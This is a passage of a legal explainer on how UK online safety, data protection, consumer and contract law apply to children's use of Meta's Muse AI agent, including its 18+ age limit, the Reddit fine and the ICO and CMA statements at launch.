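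When an adult forwards a reply from Muse to a family group, it becomes the adult's own content, and WhatsApp has the same duties towards a 13-year-old in that group as if the adult had typed it. WhatsApp would also have to update its risk assessment before adding Muse if this was a significant change to the service. Adding an agent that can read, write and pay seems significant, but Ofcom has taken no public position on whether it is.

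### The effect of an 18+ rule

If Muse is a search service, the 18+ rule in its terms does not exempt Meta from the duties to protect children. Only a highly effective age check would let Meta conclude that children cannot access it.

Without a strong age check, Meta could still try to avoid those duties by showing that few children use Muse and that it is not the kind of service that attracts them. The 18+ rule is weak evidence for this, since some teenagers will obey it and Meta shouldn't be advertising to them, but it does not exempt Muse from the duties.

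This second route would be difficult, given Ofcom's finding that eight in ten British children use AI chatbots. Muse is free, has a cuddly mascot and can help with homework as easily as with a work email. But it takes some effort to set up, and a 14-year-old may not be very interested in an agent that compares train fares. Usage data would settle the question better than guesses about what appeals to children. If Muse had 500,000 British users and only 1% were children, that would be 5,000 children, which would be hard to call insignificant.

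If Muse became a regulated service when it launched on 24 November 2026, Meta has three months, until about 24 February 2027, to complete its first children's access assessment. Meta had not published a result by early December, but this therefore doesn't indicate a breach, and the Act doesn't require Meta to publish one.

If Meta concluded that children were likely to use Muse, it would have to assess and reduce the risks to them, but it could keep its minimum age at 18. Improving its age check would be simpler than designing protections for users it says it doesn't have. The Act does not directly order Meta to install a better age check, but encouraging one is probably its main influence on Muse.

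The legal position on each of Meta's decisions is roughly this:

| Decision | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Setting the minimum age at 18 | Meta's choice |
| Checking every user's age | No general requirement, but a strong check removes the children's duties |
| Checking age before showing pornographic pictures, video or audio | Compulsory if Muse can produce them |
| Assessing whether children are likely to use Muse | Compulsory if Muse is a search or user-to-user service |
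| Assessing the risks of using people's data | Almost certainly compulsory, whatever the Online Safety Act's scope |
| Reporting to the data protection regulator during the rollout | Voluntary |

### The Children's Code

Data protection law applies to Muse whether or not it is a search service, because it handles personal data. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which official documents now also call the Information Commission, enforces this law. The ICO's Children's Code has 15 standards for online services that children are likely to use, and those services have had to follow them since September 2021.

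In 2022 the ICO confirmed that the code covers adults-only services if children are likely to use them. "Likely" means more probable than not. The ICO considers how many children use the service, research on their habits, and whether the content or design appeals to them. A handful of children getting past the age limit would not bring a service under the code.

A company whose service is covered by the code can either apply the standards to all users or establish their ages with enough certainty for the risks involved. If a service is unsuitable for children, the ICO would rather the company kept them out than tried to make it child-friendly. A self-declared age may be adequate where the risks are low, but it is hard to argue that they are low for an agent with access to someone's inbox and bank card.

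Meta would struggle to make Muse meet the code's standards for a 14-year-old user. Under the code, companies should collect as little data from children as they can, set privacy to high by default and normally leave profiling off. Muse is useful largely because it stores information about people and predicts what they might want next. A version that followed the code closely would be a different product. This gives Meta a practical reason both to exclude children and to make the exclusion work.

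The ICO and the courts must take the code into account, and a company that ignores it will find it harder to show that it complied with the UK GDPR, the main data protection law. Failing to follow the code is not automatically unlawful, because the code is not legislation.

### What the 2025 Act added

Parliament wrote part of this approach into the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which became law on 19 June that year. It amended the UK GDPR's rules on how companies design services that use personal data. A company whose online service children are likely to access must now consider how best to protect and support them. It must also take into account that children may understand the risks less well than adults, and that a 6-year-old and a 16-year-old have different needs. The Act calls these "children's higher protection matters".

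The duty depends on whether children are likely to access the service, so an 18+ label does not remove it. The Act does not set a minimum age for online services or name acceptable age checks. It requires the ICO, in its own work, to have regard to children's need for specific protection.

The test sounds like the one in the Online Safety Act, but the two laws handle age checks differently. Only certain kinds of check count under the Online Safety Act, whereas under data protection law the check has to be good enough for the risks. In theory, an age inference system might satisfy the ICO but fall short of Ofcom's standard for highly effective age assurance.

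### Fines for relying on self-declared age

The ICO fined Reddit £14.47 million in February 2026. Reddit's terms banned children under 13, but the company had no robust way of checking users' ages, and the ICO believed that many under-13s were using the site. The ICO found that Reddit had no lawful basis for using those children's data and had not properly assessed the risks to children before January 2025.

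By the time of the fine, Reddit had introduced age checks for mature content and was asking people to state their age when they opened an account. The ICO warned that people could easily lie about their age and said it would keep watching. Reddit said it would appeal, arguing that the regulator was in effect telling it to collect more private information about its users. Earlier the same month, the ICO had fined MediaLab, which owns the image-sharing site Imgur, £247,590 for similar failings.

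Only part of the Reddit decision applies to Muse. In Britain, children can consent to an online service's use of their data from the age of 13, and younger children need a parent's permission. The finding about lawful basis would therefore apply more directly to a 12-year-old on Muse than to a 16-year-old. Reddit's failure to assess risks is more relevant, because that duty also covers older children. If Meta expects teenagers to get past its age limit, it needs to have considered what would happen to their data.

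The maximum fine under the UK GDPR is £17.5 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Reddit's fine shows that the ICO will examine what a company did to enforce the minimum age in its terms.

### The ICO's statement on Muse

The ICO published its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) on the day of the launch. Paul Arnold, the ICO's chief executive, said the regulator had been clear with Meta beforehand about the company's responsibilities, particularly the need for people to understand and control how Muse uses their data. Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme that lets the ICO examine the technology, the user experience and the feedback Meta receives.

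The statement does not mention children, age checks or the limit of 18. Arnold wanted control for "users and the wider public", which may still help children, since the wider public includes, for example, a daughter whose school reports are in her father's inbox. The scheme could also produce evidence about underage users if the ICO asks for it, but the statement does not say that the ICO will ask.

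Arnold's statement refers readers to a separate post in which the ICO reminds developers of consumer agents of their data protection duties and sets out its first expectations. The ICO had already opened a call for evidence on the data protection risks of AI agents in October (Ingham, 2026, *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*). That month it also said ten AI developers had changed their data practices, and Richard Nevinson, an ICO official, said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

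### The CMA and consumer law

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer protection law. After several weeks of talks with Meta, the CMA (2026) announced on launch day that Meta had changed Muse's terms and conditions to make them fairer. The CMA will keep reviewing how Muse works and says it will act if it has concerns.

Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) notes that the CMA neither said which clauses had changed nor formally approved Muse. There is no reason to assume the changes included the age limit, though they might have. TechRadar's *‘Privacy must be built into consumer-facing agentic products’* reported that the regulators had worked with Meta to ensure Muse complied with privacy law, which is more than the regulators themselves said. Both regulators left responsibility for compliance with Meta.

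The CMA's account of its talks with Meta doesn't mention children, but the CMA's general requirements could still matter to them. The CMA expects companies to present an agent as it works in practice. If Meta told parents that Muse was only for adults while large numbers of children were using it, someone could argue that the description was misleading. Consumer law also prohibits advertising that directly urges children to buy things. It gives extra protection to people who are vulnerable because of their age, if a company could have foreseen the problem. The CMA has not made any of these arguments about Muse.

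Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide whether a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover without going to court. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) counts 20 investigations under these powers by October 2026 and more than £11.8 million in fines since April 2025. Trainline, a Muse partner, is one of the companies under investigation, but its case began before Muse reached Britain.

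### Purchases by under-18s

Contract law gives Meta a commercial reason to prefer adults. In England and Wales, people under 18 can usually cancel a contract, while the business remains bound by it. The main exceptions are contracts for employment or training that benefit the young person, and contracts for "necessaries", meaning goods or services that suit their circumstances and that they actually need. A 16-year-old without a winter coat would probably have to pay a reasonable price for one, but probably wouldn't be bound by a purchase of £300 festival tickets.

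Lying about one's age does not change this, although a court can order a minor to give back what they bought. Northern Ireland has much the same rules.

In Scotland, by contrast, people can make binding contracts from the age of 16, but someone who made a seriously unfavourable one at 16 or 17 can ask a court to set it aside before they turn 21. They normally lose that right if they tricked the other party about their age. Under-16s can make only the kinds of contract that are usual for someone of their age and circumstances, on reasonable terms, which would include buying a bus ticket but probably not a package holiday.

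Using Muse can involve at least two contracts that a minor might escape. The first is with Meta, and it covers any paid subscription and who is responsible when Muse makes a mistake. The second is with any shop where Muse helps the user buy something. Ingham reports that Meta will take a fee on transactions Muse helps to arrange and that shopping is Muse's most popular use in North America, so cancelled sales could cost Meta money and annoy its partners.

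A limit of 18 is simpler for Meta than separate rules for Scotland and England. But simplicity can't fully explain the limit, because shops every day sell to teenagers who pay by debit card, and Meta lets 13-year-olds agree to the terms of its other products. The limit also doesn't remove the legal risk, because a 17-year-old who signs up with a false date of birth has the same right to back out of the contract as one who gave their real age.

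### Regulatory action up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, no British regulator appears to have opened a formal investigation into Muse, fined Meta over it or ordered changes to it. The CMA opened a separate competition investigation on 30 October into Meta's terms for news publishers and other content businesses (CMA, 2026).

The Financial Conduct Authority told technology companies to work out whether their agents provide regulated services such as payments or financial advice, according to The News International's *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026). This warning has little to do with age.

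Ofcom has been involved mainly through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which it runs with the other three regulators. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement from 30 October, sets out how existing law applies to personal agents. On 16 November the DRCF (2026) published a letter to ministers about what it expects from companies that launch such agents. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the DRCF's complaint that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open". The regulators have also opened an online form for people to describe problems with Muse and other agents. The form covers consumer protection, privacy and payments, so a parent worried about a child's safety would have to file the complaint under one of those.

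The next deadline in the law is 31 December 2026, by which ministers must report on their progress towards using the new power to extend the Online Safety Act's illegal-content rules to AI services. Winston Taylor quotes the definition, which covers any internet service that can generate AI content, in whatever proportion. Muse would easily meet this definition, whether or not browsing three shops counts as a search.
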